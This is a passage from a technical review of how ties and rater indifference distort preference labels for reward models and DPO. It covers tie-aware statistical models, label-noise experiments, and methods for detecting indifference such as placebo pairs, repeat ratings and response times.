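Chen and colleagues set $\theta = 3$ and $\nu = 1$, so that two equally good answers tie half the time in both models. If A is better by a margin of 1, the Rao-Kupper model predicts that A wins 48% of the time, B wins 11% and the rest are ties. Davidson's model predicts 39% wins for A, 14% wins for B and 47% ties.

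In both models, a recorded tie pulls the two scores together, but by different amounts. When the reward model scores A one point too high, the pull is 0.37 under Rao-Kupper and 0.12 under Davidson. Recording half a vote for each answer in the ordinary model gives a pull of 0.23.

In both models, the chance of a tie also depends only on the margin and one fixed constant, which does not fit Tang and colleagues' finding that draws are more common on easy questions. Butler and Whelan describe a version of Davidson's model that gives each option its own tendency to tie. Statisticians proposed it because some chess players draw more often than others. For chatbot answers, a separate constant for each question might work better. A tie would still mean that the two scores are close, so the models could not represent a rater who is torn between consolation and funeral advice.

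### How forcing a choice distorts preference strength

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, asked what happens when raters would sometimes report a tie but have to choose. They assumed that the Rao-Kupper model describes the raters and that raters flip a coin when they would have reported a tie. A's share of the forced choices is then its share of clear wins plus half of the ties. If a company fits the ordinary Bradley-Terry model to these choices, the true margin $m$ becomes

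$$\hat m = m + \log\left(\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-m}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-m}}\right)$$

The added term always has the opposite sign to $m$, so the estimated preference is weaker than the real one. The error remains even with unlimited data, but it cannot exceed $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$, which is 0.51 when $\theta = 3$. Liu and colleagues consider this substantial, citing an analysis in which ten reward models gave 83.6% of HH-RLHF pairs an average margin between −0.6 and 2.94.

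The same calculation works for Davidson's model and for a company that lets raters report ties but discards them. The table uses the constants that Chen and colleagues chose.

| Model of the raters | True margin | Estimate if raters flip a coin on ties | Estimate if the company discards ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | 1 | 0.77 | 1.47 |
| Rao-Kupper | 3 | 2.54 | 3.98 |
| Davidson | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
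| Davidson | 3 | 1.50 | 3.00 |

Forcing a choice shrinks the margin in both models. With these constants, it halves every margin under Davidson, so a company could undo the shrinkage by doubling all the scores. Under Rao-Kupper, it shrinks a margin of 1 by 23% but a margin of 3 by only 15%, because ties are rarer when one answer is much better. Random recording mistakes, by contrast, shrink the largest margins most.

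Discarding ties, as the InstructGPT team did, gives the correct margin if Davidson's model describes the raters, but exaggerates every preference if the Rao-Kupper model does. To tell which model applies, a company would need to know how its raters decide to report a tie.

In all of these cases, the better answer keeps the higher score, but this depends on the assumption that raters break ties by flipping a coin. Suppose they instead give 70% of ties to the longer answer, and the shorter answer is better by a margin of 0.4. Under Rao-Kupper with $\theta = 3$, the shorter answer would win 33% of the time, the longer one would win 18%, and 49% would be ties. When raters have to choose, the longer answer gets 70% of those ties and wins 52% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to score the worse answer higher.

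## Training experiments with wrong labels and with ties

According to the formulas, random mistakes shrink reward margins but leave the better answer ahead, while mistakes with a shared cause can put the worse answer ahead. Researchers have tested parts of this by training on data with deliberately corrupted labels. Others have added ties to the training data to see whether they help.

### Swapping labels at random

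Wu ran the largest of these experiments on HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 training pairs. Wu made seven versions of the data: one unchanged, four with the chosen and rejected answers swapped in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs, and two with swaps only in particular pairs. Wu then trained two networks on each version, both small by current standards, running the one with 86 million parameters five times and the one with two billion parameters three times. This gave 56 reward models, which Wu tested on 8,552 further pairs with their original labels.

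The average reward margin halved when Wu swapped 16.3% of the labels for the small network and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer higher, fell much less. For the small network, it dropped 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. It reached chance only at 50%, where the labels carry no information. Wu argues that a company watching only accuracy would not notice the damage.

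Random flips alone would shrink a model's margin, so a smaller margin is not in itself damage. If a model fitted the recorded choices perfectly, its margin on a 90% preference would halve at a swap rate of 19%, and its margin on a nearly even preference would halve at 25%. The small network's margin halved at 16.3%, roughly as predicted for strong preferences. The larger network's margin halved at 32.6%, a higher rate than this calculation allows, so something else must have helped to preserve it. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more noise.

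In Wu's other measurements, the model also seems to lose confidence. As the swap rate rose from 0% to 50%, the share of test pairs that the model got right with high confidence fell from 39% to almost nothing, but the share it got wrong with high confidence did not rise.

The swaps also did some harm to the ranking, more than is apparent from the accuracy figures. The small network started at about 67% accuracy, and guessing gives 50%, so a loss of 4.5 points is about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. With 30% of labels swapped, it also ranked 20% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Random swaps preserve the ranking only when there is enough data to average them out. Under a bound proved by Chowdhury and colleagues, training with 30% of labels swapped requires about six times as many comparisons for the same guarantee as training with none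 swapped.

Wu estimates that 10–15% of the labels in HH-RLHF were wrong before any were swapped. But Anthropic's researchers agreed with its raters 63% of the time, which implies that about 25% were wrong if both groups make independent mistakes equally often. If 25% were already wrong, swapping 16.3% of the labels brings the total to about 33%.

### Choosing the best of 64 answers

To see whether swapped labels would affect what users read, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Wu then took the answer that each reward model scored highest among the first one, two, four and so on, up to all 64. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected answers.

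With the original labels, choosing from more answers raised this score by 0.335. The gain shrank as Wu swapped more labels, and it was about zero when 50% were swapped. The shrinking gain is better evidence of harm than the halved margins, because compressing the scores alone would not have changed which answers were chosen.

The judge was a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, and no person compared the answers. The test therefore measures how far each model's preferences differ from those of the model trained on the original labels, which may themselves be flawed. The result at 50% was also certain in advance, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about quality.

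Wu stresses that every reward model, even the one trained at 50%, gave its own picks higher scores as the number of answers grew. Any scoring rule would do this, because the highest of 64 random numbers is usually higher than the highest of four.

### Reversing the closest pairs

Wu's last two conditions are the most relevant to tied pairs. In the "hard swap", Wu corrupted the 30% of pairs with the lowest margins, and in the "easy swap" the 30% with the highest. The hard swap nearly destroyed the signal in both networks. The small network ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the original model after the hard swap, compared with 23% after the easy swap. Wu concludes that mistakes on ambiguous pairs, where people are most likely to miss a swapped answer, do far more damage than the same number of mistakes on clear ones.

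This does not show what happens when indifferent raters have to choose. Wu's description implies that the hard swap reversed every label in the selected 30%, giving the close pairs a consistent direction opposite to the original labels. Raters who pick at random would go against the original label only about half the time, which would reverse about 15% of all labels and leave the close pairs without a consistent direction. Raters could produce something similar to the swap only if they shared a strong bias that ran against the original labels.

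The result is also hard to explain. A reversed label affects training most when the model would otherwise rank the pair with confidence, so reversing the clearest pairs should do the most harm. Wu does not say which model the margins came from, or whether the "lowest" margins were near zero or strongly negative, which would mean that the model's ranking contradicted the label.

That distinction could matter a great deal. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports the opposite result from a similar experiment. Reversing the labels of the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength, which the researchers regarded as mostly mislabelled, improved the reward model. Assigning random labels to the close pairs in Wu's experiment would imitate indifferent raters much better.

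### Did noisier labels make length matter more?

Wu also reports that reward models rely more on length as their labels get worse, with the correlation between length and reward rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with 50% of them swapped. But the 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, while the 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which compares only their rank order.

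The Pearson correlation between length and reward is 0.16 with no swaps, 0.22 at both 10% and 20%, 0.29 at 30%, and 0.15 at 50%. Length became a better predictor of reward up to 30%, but at 50% it was no better than with no swaps. Wu attributes the drop at 50% to scores being compressed towards zero. Compression alone cannot explain it, because shrinking all the scores by the same factor leaves a Pearson correlation unchanged.

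The increase up to 30% is more relevant to real data. Random flips weaken every pattern in the labels, but a model can still learn a simple feature that varies in almost every pair, such as length, when subtler signs of quality have become too faint to learn. Random mistakes could therefore strengthen a length bias that came from other raters. A model cannot learn a preference for length from completely random labels, so the Spearman correlation at 50% must have another cause, possibly how the network processes long texts.

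### How much random noise is tolerable?

Wu's accuracy figures agree with earlier work. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels at random in four datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to seven billion parameters. They concluded that performance was unaffected until 30–40% of the labels were wrong, a figure that later papers often repeat.

Their own results are less reassuring. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The lowest figure came from a seven-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, the least robust dataset for three of the four models. If that model's best accuracy had been 70%, for example, it would have fallen to about 55%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

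Shen and colleagues' explanation for the tolerance matches the flip formula. As they flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, usually without crossing it. They also tested whether similar answers make poor training data, by comparing pairs of clearly different answers with a random set of pairs of the same size. The clearly different pairs often helped the smallest model but made little difference to the larger ones. This experiment did not isolate ties, because two similar answers can differ in one important fact and the researchers had removed the declared ties from the only dataset that had them.

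Chatbots may be more sensitive to noise than the accuracy of reward models suggests. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) studied DPO, which directly trains the chatbot to increase the likelihood of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback and compared its answers with those of a model trained on unflipped labels. A separate reward model judged the answers, so 50% means the two models' answers were equally good.

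| Labels flipped at random | Ordinary DPO | DPO corrected for the known flip rate | Luo and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 55.1% |

The correction in the third column, by Chowdhury and colleagues, undoes the shrinkage on average. It recovered only part of the loss, so smaller margins were probably not the whole problem.

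Luo and colleagues' method gives less weight to labels that the partly trained model contradicts. It beat training on the unflipped labels at every flip rate, though probably not by finding the flips, since it flagged only about 30% of them, along with 11–13% of the correct labels. Another method, *PLC-DPO* (2026), did about as well even though it applied its corrections to flipped and correct labels alike. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were flipped, perhaps because they are less affected by the mistakes already in UltraFeedback or keep the chatbot from fitting its data too closely.

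### Why software cannot find the ties afterwards

Luo and colleagues also proved a limit on what any such method can find. Suppose that a label is equally likely to be flipped or correct, and that the true reward margin $m$ is known. With one label per pair, even the best possible test for a flip is wrong with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|m|}}$$

This is 5% for a margin of 3, 27% for a margin of 1 and 50% for a tied pair. On a tie, the test does no better than chance, even with more pairs.

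Several recent methods drop the assumption that all labels are equally likely to be wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the probability that each pair's label is wrong from the pair's content and how the two answers relate. It still assumes that the rater had a preference and that something, such as a distraction, then corrupted the label, but an indifferent rater had no preference to corrupt. *PLC-DPO* comes closer to handling indifference because it sorts pairs into correct, flipped and tied. However, it sorts them by the margins of the chatbot in training, and if raters share a habit of favouring long answers, the chatbot may already have learned a large margin for pairs that are really tied.

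Random mistakes seem fairly harmless when they fall mostly on close calls. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) trained on judgments of which of two pairs of answers showed the stronger preference. It flipped these judgments more often when the two preferences were similar in strength, and its method remained robust. These flips resemble the choices of indifferent raters more closely than Wu's hard swap does, although the labels compared pairs of answers rather than individual answers.

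Mistakes tied to an irrelevant feature were much worse in a simulation by Luo and colleagues. Their artificial options had 10 or 50 numerical features, and a set of true weights determined which option was better. The researchers flipped labels mostly on pairs with high values of a feature unrelated to the true preference, then measured the angle between the true and learned weights. The angle was about 9 degrees with correct labels. With ordinary DPO, it was 16 degrees when 10% of the labels were flipped and 58 degrees when 40% were flipped. None of the other methods did noticeably better at 40%.

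This happened only when the features had a lopsided distribution. The same kind of flips left the direction intact when the features were symmetric. The simulation confirms that systematic mistakes can teach a model the wrong preferences, but it cannot show how often human raters make such mistakes.

### Adding ties to direct preference optimization

Chen and colleagues tested whether ties, which developers discard, are useful training data. For translation, they had a model translate each sentence 32 times and scored the results with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations made a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores made a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and 800 of each for French to English. They also trained a model to summarise Reddit posts using human choices between summaries. They treated about 14,000 of these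 pairs (15%) as tied because an earlier DPO model had given each the smallest margin of any pair for the same post.

Ordinary DPO requires a winner for every pair, so the researchers labeled the slightly higher-scoring translation in each tied pair as the winner. Adding tied pairs to the training data made both translations and summaries worse. The summary result is more relevant here because people had chosen the winners of those pairs. It supports the common practice of dropping close pairs, if the alternative is to treat them as clear wins.

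The harm disappeared when Chen and colleagues labelled the same pairs as ties and replaced the Bradley-Terry formula with the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model. The resulting models' best translations and summaries were about as good as those from DPO trained only on clear pairs, and the models stayed closer to the starting model.

The researchers also taught the model to recognise ties. They tested this on new translation pairs, again using the automatic measure to decide which were tied.

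| Training | Clear pairs recognised | Tied pairs recognised | Typical spread of margins on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 87% | 33% | 13.2 |
| Ordinary DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72% | 62% | 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper version, clear and tied pairs | 75% | 72% | 1.3 |

The last column gives the standard deviation. The average margin on tied pairs was close to zero in all three cases, but after training on clear pairs alone, large margins in both directions cancelled out to produce that average. The model had strong preferences between translations of nearly equal quality. Discarding ties may therefore keep arbitrary human choices out of the data but still produce a model that chooses arbitrarily.

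*Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, found the same problem with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and found that a loss that allows for ties brought the margins on tied pairs close to zero. But how ties are handled does not always matter. *RENEW* (2026) trained models to predict what happens next in three simple puzzle environments, and compared leaving ties out with giving each option half a vote. The differences were small, and neither method was consistently better.

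Liu and colleagues wanted to test tie-aware training on chatbot answers but could not find enough human data with ties, so they used two AI models to judge whether the answers in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, one model labeled 847 as ties and the other labeled 3,553. The higher count is about 2% of the pairs, whereas 11% of votes for a typical pair of models in Chatbot Arena are ties, so the AI models may have missed many pairs that people would call equal.

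Because so few ties would hardly have affected training, the researchers built smaller datasets with a higher share of them. The more ties a dataset contained, the more often the tie-aware chatbot beat one trained with ordinary DPO. The two AI models took turns as labeller and judge. The test favoured the new method, because ordinary DPO had to treat each tie as a win.

### Ties that teach a model what to ignore

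A tie can also indicate which features do not matter. If a long and a short answer are equally good, length alone should not change the score. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in Crome, a method developed mainly at Google DeepMind.

Crome creates ties by attaching two existing answers to an unrelated question, so nobody has to list irrelevant features such as length or formatting in advance. For example, two answers about basil plants are equally useless to someone who asked how to change a bicycle tyre, even if one is longer and has neater headings. The training data labels them as tied, and the loss treats each answer as having a 50% probability of being preferred.

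Ties alone could teach a reward model to ignore too much, so Crome also includes pairs with a clear winner. A language model identifies qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. From all these artificial pairs, the researchers kept the ones that an ordinary reward model got wrong or judged with low confidence.

The researchers trained three base models on UltraFeedback plus the new pairs, and compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. The table gives the accuracy of the versions that use the Bradley-Terry formula on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models score the better answer higher.

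| Base model | Ordinary | RRM | Crome | Crome's change from RRM on safety | Crome's change from RRM on hard chat questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% | +10.9 | −3.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% | +6.5 | −1.0 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% | +9.9 | +4.3 |

Most of Crome's gain over RRM came from questions about safety and reasoning. On ordinary chat, Crome scored one to two points lower than RRM with all three base models.

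These totals combine the effect of the ties with that of the rewritten answers. To separate the two, Srivastava and colleagues trained a version of Crome without ties, and it did worse than every version with ties. They also tried ties between two relevant answers. To make these, they rewrote the worse answer to match the content of the better one but kept the worse answer's style. This version did best on a test with reworded and cluttered text, but the version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. Matching the content is difficult, and if the rewrite is still slightly worse than the better answer, the tie is false.

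Crome is good evidence that reliable ties can make a reward model less dependent on superficial features. Its ties are reliable because the researchers constructed them, whereas a rater who clicks "equal" may just be tired or unable to judge. Its ties are also unusual because both answers miss the question. Learning to ignore length in those pairs may not fully carry over to pairs of good answers.

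### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares raters who have to choose with raters who can decline. Wu and Luo and colleagues flipped labels by computer, Chen and colleagues identified ties with automatic scores, and Crome created ties artificially. No one seems to have published the obvious experiment, which would be to show the same pairs of chatbot answers to two randomly assigned groups of raters, only one of which has a "no preference" option, and then train a reward model on each group's labels.

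Liu and colleagues describe a similar procedure, in which raters may declare a tie and then have to pick a winner for each tied pair. They only simulated it, and they assumed that raters would pick at random, which still needs testing. They call a comparison on real human ties the most compelling experiment, and cite the cost of labelling as the obstacle. Asking the same people twice would be weaker than using two groups, because someone who has just called two answers equal knows that the second choice is arbitrary and may make it differently.

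Before any training, the researchers could take the pairs that most of the first group called equal and check whether the second group split evenly or leaned towards, say, the longer answer. They could then train one reward model on the forced choices, one on the first group's labels without the ties, and one on those labels with the ties included, and test all three on new pairs in which the longer answer is worse. If forced raters pick at random, the three models should rank the answers in much the same way and differ mainly in how far apart they score them. If forced raters share a preference for length, the model trained on their choices should score the longer answer higher more often than the other two do.

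## How to detect indifference when collecting ratings

A company can better identify which choices come from indifference by changing what it asks raters, and most of these changes cost little. But indifference is hardest to detect in the most harmful case, when raters share a habit such as favouring the longer answer.

### A third answer

The simplest way to detect indifference is to add a "no preference" button. Gustav Fechner and most other early researchers on perception let people say they were undecided. Researchers dropped this option when signal detection theory arrived, and began telling people to guess instead.

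García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, argue for bringing it back. In their model, a person comparing the lengths of two lines gets a noisy impression of each. The judgment depends on $D$, the second impression minus the first, and on two boundaries, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$:

- If $D$ is below $\delta_1$, the person judges the first line to be longer.
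- If $D$ is above $\delta_2$, the person judges the second line to be longer.
- If $D$ is between the boundaries, the person is undecided.

An undecided person who has only two buttons must guess, and may guess "first" more often than "second". Suppose the lines look equally long on average, $D$ has a variance of 2, and the person is undecided when $D$ is between −1 and 1. They judge the first line longer 24% of the time and the second longer 24% of the time, and are undecided the other 52%. If they guess "first" in 70% of the undecided cases, they answer "first" 60% of the time. Someone who is never undecided, but who switches from "first" to "second" when $D$ reaches 0.37 instead of 0, also answers "first" 60% of the time.

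Varying the length of one line doesn't help much, because both accounts can then predict almost the same curve. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana found this problem in data from two people who compared vertical with horizontal lines. Orientation is known to affect how long a line looks. With two buttons, the data still fitted the assumption that orientation made no difference, as long as the analysis allowed for indecision. When the same people had three buttons, that assumption fitted very badly. In 2,000 simulated experiments, three buttons also gave more accurate estimates than two from the same number of trials.

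Ratings of AI answers have the same ambiguity. If raters choose the first of two similar answers 60% of the time, they may often be indifferent and guess the first, or they may always have a slight preference but need a little more evidence to choose the second.

Other researchers doubt that people have a zone of indecision at all. In *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019) asked 32 people whether a striped pattern pointed up or down. They varied the instructions so that the same tilt sometimes called for the opposite key. A person who misperceives the tilt changes keys when the instructions change, while a person who favours one key keeps pressing it. Thirty people misperceived the tilt, and 15 of them also favoured a key.

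The researchers then compared the indecision model with a model that has a single shifted switching point, using the 19 sets of answers in which someone favoured a key. The shifted-point model did better in 18 of them. A simpler version of the indecision model, with boundaries equally far from zero, did worse than the shifted-point model in all 19.

This is weaker evidence against indecision than it seems. Participants had only two possible answers, so nobody could report being undecided, and the comparison penalised the indecision model for having two extra parameters. But if Linares and colleagues are right, people always lean slightly one way, and they would press "no preference" when the lean seems too small to mention. That threshold will depend on the instructions, so a company should compare tie rates only between raters who were given the same instructions.

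Their method could also be useful for AI ratings. A company could ask raters to pick the better answer in some pairs and the worse answer in others. A rater who clicks left out of habit will do so for both questions, but a rater who thinks the left answer is better will click right when asked for the worse one.

### What the button misses, and how to count it

Many people state a preference even between identical samples, so a "no preference" button will miss many ties. It can also collect answers from raters who can't judge. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, annotators could choose "tie" or a separate label, "both bad / cannot judge". The second label keeps raters who can't judge out of the ties, but it groups them with raters who know that both answers are bad. Someone may know that two answers about a database are wrong and still be able to say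 which is worse. Separate buttons for "equally good or bad" and "I can't tell" would be clearer.

Raters sometimes report ties even when the answers are not near-duplicates. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them and the other did not. The researchers had picked pairs in which this made a substantial difference. People rated the answers "about the same" in 148 of 821 judgments (18%).

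The company also has to decide how to count ties. Suppose 45 people prefer A, 35 prefer B and 20 have no preference. A's share of the vote is 56% if the company drops the ties and 55% if it counts each tie as half a vote for each option. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports that counting ties shrinks the smallest estimated gaps between chatbots, so dropping them makes close contests look easier to settle than they are.

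### Letting raters accept several answers

Another approach is to let raters mark every answer they find reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studied this as a way to check AI judges against people. A rater deciding whether a comment is toxic could mark "yes", "no" or both.

If raters must choose one of two answers and split evenly, they may disagree, or they may all find both answers reasonable and pick at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone cannot distinguish these cases, even if raters make no mistakes. The problem disappears if there is an option for every combination of answers that raters might accept. For a yes-or-no question, it is enough to add "maybe" and tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

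With two chatbot answers, letting raters mark every answer they accept amounts to adding an "either" button. Marking is more useful with longer lists. If a rater accepts three answers out of four, the company learns from one screen that the rater preferred each of the three to the rejected one, and it also gets three possible ties between accepted answers. These are only possible ties because a rater could be content with two answers and still slightly prefer one.

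In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item with a complete set of options was as good for selecting an AI judge as three ratings per item with an incomplete set. Consistently picking one acceptable option over another often did more harm than careless mistakes.

They also tested their approach on existing toxicity ratings, where the usual method selected an AI judge that performed up to 34% worse than the best alternative. But those ratings contained only single answers, so the researchers had to assume how often people who had not called a comment toxic would also have accepted that label. The 34% figure partly depends on that assumption. They have not shown how raters behave when they can mark several answers.

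### Placebo pairs

As in taste tests, pairs of identical answers can provide a baseline for interpreting the "no preference" button. Suppose raters press the button for 40% of placebo pairs and 10% of ordinary pairs. If they recognise ordinary ties equally often, and never press the button when they have a preference, then the share of ordinary pairs that are tied is

$$\frac{0.10}{0.40} = 0.25$$

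or 25%, two and a half times what the button alone suggests.

The calculation assumes that raters recognise both kinds of tie equally often, which is doubtful because identical text is easy to spot. If raters press "no preference" for 80% of placebo pairs because they notice the repetition, the same calculation gives only 12.5%. For text, the result is therefore probably an underestimate.

Placebo pairs can also show whether raters favor one side of the screen, since position is the only difference between the two copies. They can't show whether raters prefer longer answers, because both copies are the same length.

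### Asking again with the sides swapped

Indifferent raters who guess will often change their choice when they see the same pair again. Swapping the sides the second time also exposes raters who choose by position, because a rater who clicks left both times will have chosen a different option each time.

Suppose raters reverse their choice on 15% of pairs, and that only indifferent raters do so. Let $q$ be the probability that an indifferent rater picks the answer shown first. When the sides are swapped, the rater's choice reverses if they pick the first answer both times or the second both times, so

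$$\text{share of tied pairs} = \frac{\text{share of choices that reverse}}{q^2+(1-q)^2}$$

If indifferent raters guess evenly, half of their choices reverse, and 30% of the pairs are tied. If they pick the first answer 70% of the time, 58% of their choices reverse, and about 26% of the pairs are tied. If they always pick the first answer, all of their choices reverse, and 15% of the pairs are tied.

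The reversals help to estimate $q$. Suppose raters pick the first answer both times in 127 of 1,000 repeated pairs and the second both times in 23. The ratio of these counts should be about $q^2/(1-q)^2$. The square root of 127/23 is 2.35, which gives a $q$ of about 0.7. If raters guessed evenly, the two counts would be similar.

Ordinary mistakes make all these estimates too high. If raters who do have a preference click the wrong answer 5% of the time, they will reverse 9.5% of their choices. With even guessing on ties, the tied share $t$ then has to satisfy

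$$0.15 = 0.5t + 0.095(1-t)$$

which gives about 14% instead of 30%. A company therefore needs to know its raters' error rate. It could estimate this from pairs in which one answer is obviously bad, although raters probably make more mistakes on ordinary pairs.

Other influences make the estimates too low. A rater may remember the pair and repeat the earlier choice to be consistent, or may have come to like the chosen answer because they chose it. Waiting a few days before showing the pair again reduces the first problem but perhaps not the second.

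The test's biggest weakness is that swapping the sides doesn't change cues such as length. A rater who always chooses the longer answer in a tie never reverses, so the test detects none of that rater's ties. If raters choose the longer answer in 78% of ties, they reverse only 34% of their choices on tied pairs. With 30% of pairs tied, about 10% of all choices would reverse, and the formula that assumes even guessing would put the tied share at 21%.

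Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend repeating questions in different words to find answers that depend on the wording. Rewording doesn't solve the length problem either.

### Pairs that differ in one cue

A company can check whether raters share a habit of choosing longer answers by showing them pairs with the same content but different lengths. For example, two answers about growing basil might recommend the same windowsill, watering and picking, one in 60 words and the other in 90. If raters have to choose and they pick the longer answer in 70 of 100 such pairs, they are probably not choosing at random, since random choices would favor the longer answer in 40 to 60 pairs about 95% of the time.

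The two versions in each pair have to be equal in content. A language model can draft the longer version, but an added phrase may explain something or make a step easier to follow, so someone has to check that neither version contains information missing from the other. The company should also randomise which version appears on which side.

Raters might also choose the longer version because they like it better. The small-improvement test can help check this. The company could add a noticeable spelling mistake to the longer version and show the pair to another group of raters. If most of them choose the shorter version, length was probably only breaking ties. If they still choose the longer one, they value the extra length more than correct spelling, and the company may want its reward model to learn that.

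This method finds only the cues that someone thinks to test. Length, bullet points and a confident opening sentence would each need their own set of pairs. The method may also exaggerate how much raters rely on a cue, because raters who have to choose between two versions with the same content have little else to go by. In an ordinary tied pair, length is one of many differences that could affect the choice.

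### How long the rater takes

Close decisions tend to take longer than easy ones, and a website can easily record response times. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a version of this model with simple formulas for the choice and the response time.

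Let $r$ be how much better A is than B, and let $a$ be the amount of evidence a person needs before deciding. The probability of choosing A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2ar}}$$

and the average decision time is

$$E[T] = \frac{a\tanh(ar)}{r}$$

or $a^2$ when the options are tied. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward margin of $2ar$. The second adds information that the click does not contain.

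Suppose $a = 1$ and one unit of time is ten seconds. People then take ten seconds on average to choose between tied options. If A is better by $r = 2$, they choose it 98% of the time and take 4.8 seconds on average, about half as long as for the tied pair.

Response times are especially informative when raters nearly always choose the same option. If $r$ rises from 2 to 3, the share choosing A increases only from 98.2% to 99.8%, but the average response time falls by almost a third. For simple reward models, Sawarni and colleagues prove that using response times can greatly reduce the error when differences in reward are large. The same formulas imply that this advantage disappears as all the pairs approach ties, so response times don't help much in deciding which of two nearly equal answers is slightly better.

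Response times may help to distinguish indifference from disagreement, however. Votes split evenly both when everyone is indifferent and when half of the raters strongly prefer A ($r = 2$) and half strongly prefer B ($r = -2$), but decisions take ten seconds on average in the first case and 4.8 seconds in the second. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that choices and times together can reveal the average preference of people who disagree, even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice. The method assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence to decide.

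The approach works well for simple options. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) analysed choices between payments at different dates. It fitted a model to 100 choices from each person and predicted another 40 with an average error rate of 6%. Using response times gave better predictions than using choices alone.

Chatbot answers take much longer to read than two sums of money. In the ten-second example, a tie adds about five seconds, about as long as it takes to read 21 more words at four words a second. Sawarni and colleagues accept that the time needed to take in the options may depend on the text, but say their method is not very sensitive to small errors in estimating it.

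Careless raters cause another problem. A rater who needs half as much evidence ($a = 0.5$) takes only 2.5 seconds on a tied pair, less than the 4.8 seconds a careful rater takes on a clear one. A company that treated every fast click as a strong preference would give the careless rater's guesses extra weight.

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both problems by comparing response times only within groups, such as pairs judged by the same rater or pairs of similar length. Their method trains a reward model to give larger margins to the pairs in each group that seem to show stronger preferences. With simulated response times, it needed 61–83% as much data as an ordinary reward model to perform equally well.

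Response time was not a useful sign of preference strength in real data from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared chatbot answers and four people judged each pair. Agreement among the four raters was a much better sign. Using it in training raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a standard test, by 3 percentage points over ordinary training. It also reduced the number of pairs needed by about 30%, but that figure does not account for collecting four ratings per pair.

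Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the response times were uninformative because raters also had to judge separate qualities and write justifications before moving on. Recording the time of the first click might be more informative. Echenique and colleagues note that standard datasets for training language models do not record response times, so there has been little chance to test this.

### Asking how strong the preference is

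Many projects ask raters whether an answer is "slightly" or "much" better. If raters often pick "slightly" only because they had to choose, they should change those judgments more often than "much better" ones when they rate the same pairs again. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged some of their pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgment | Same answer preferred three days later |
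|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |

The researchers considered the "slightly better" judgments too unreliable, so they trained and tested their reward model only on the "much better" ones, which made up 291 of the 673 judgments that expressed a preference. The sample was small, and a difference of this size could easily have arisen by chance.

Even the weaker result does not show that most slight preferences were guesses, because switching to "about the same" on the second occasion also counted as a change, and someone with a real but slight preference might do that. It is more worrying that a quarter of the "much better" judgments did not last three days, although people could have said that the answers were about the same.

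The strength label also helped less than expected in MultiPref. When Kaufmann and colleagues used raters' distinction between slight and clear preferences, the score on RewardBench 2 rose by a statistically insignificant 0.6 points. They suggest that people report strength inconsistently. They compared labels within each rater, which at least avoids treating one person's "slightly" as equal to another's.

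### Changing how people choose

A company could give raters a better basis for choosing instead of detecting ties. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), using a simple game in which a vehicle collects points on its way to a destination. Participants learned the scoring and then compared pairs of short paths.

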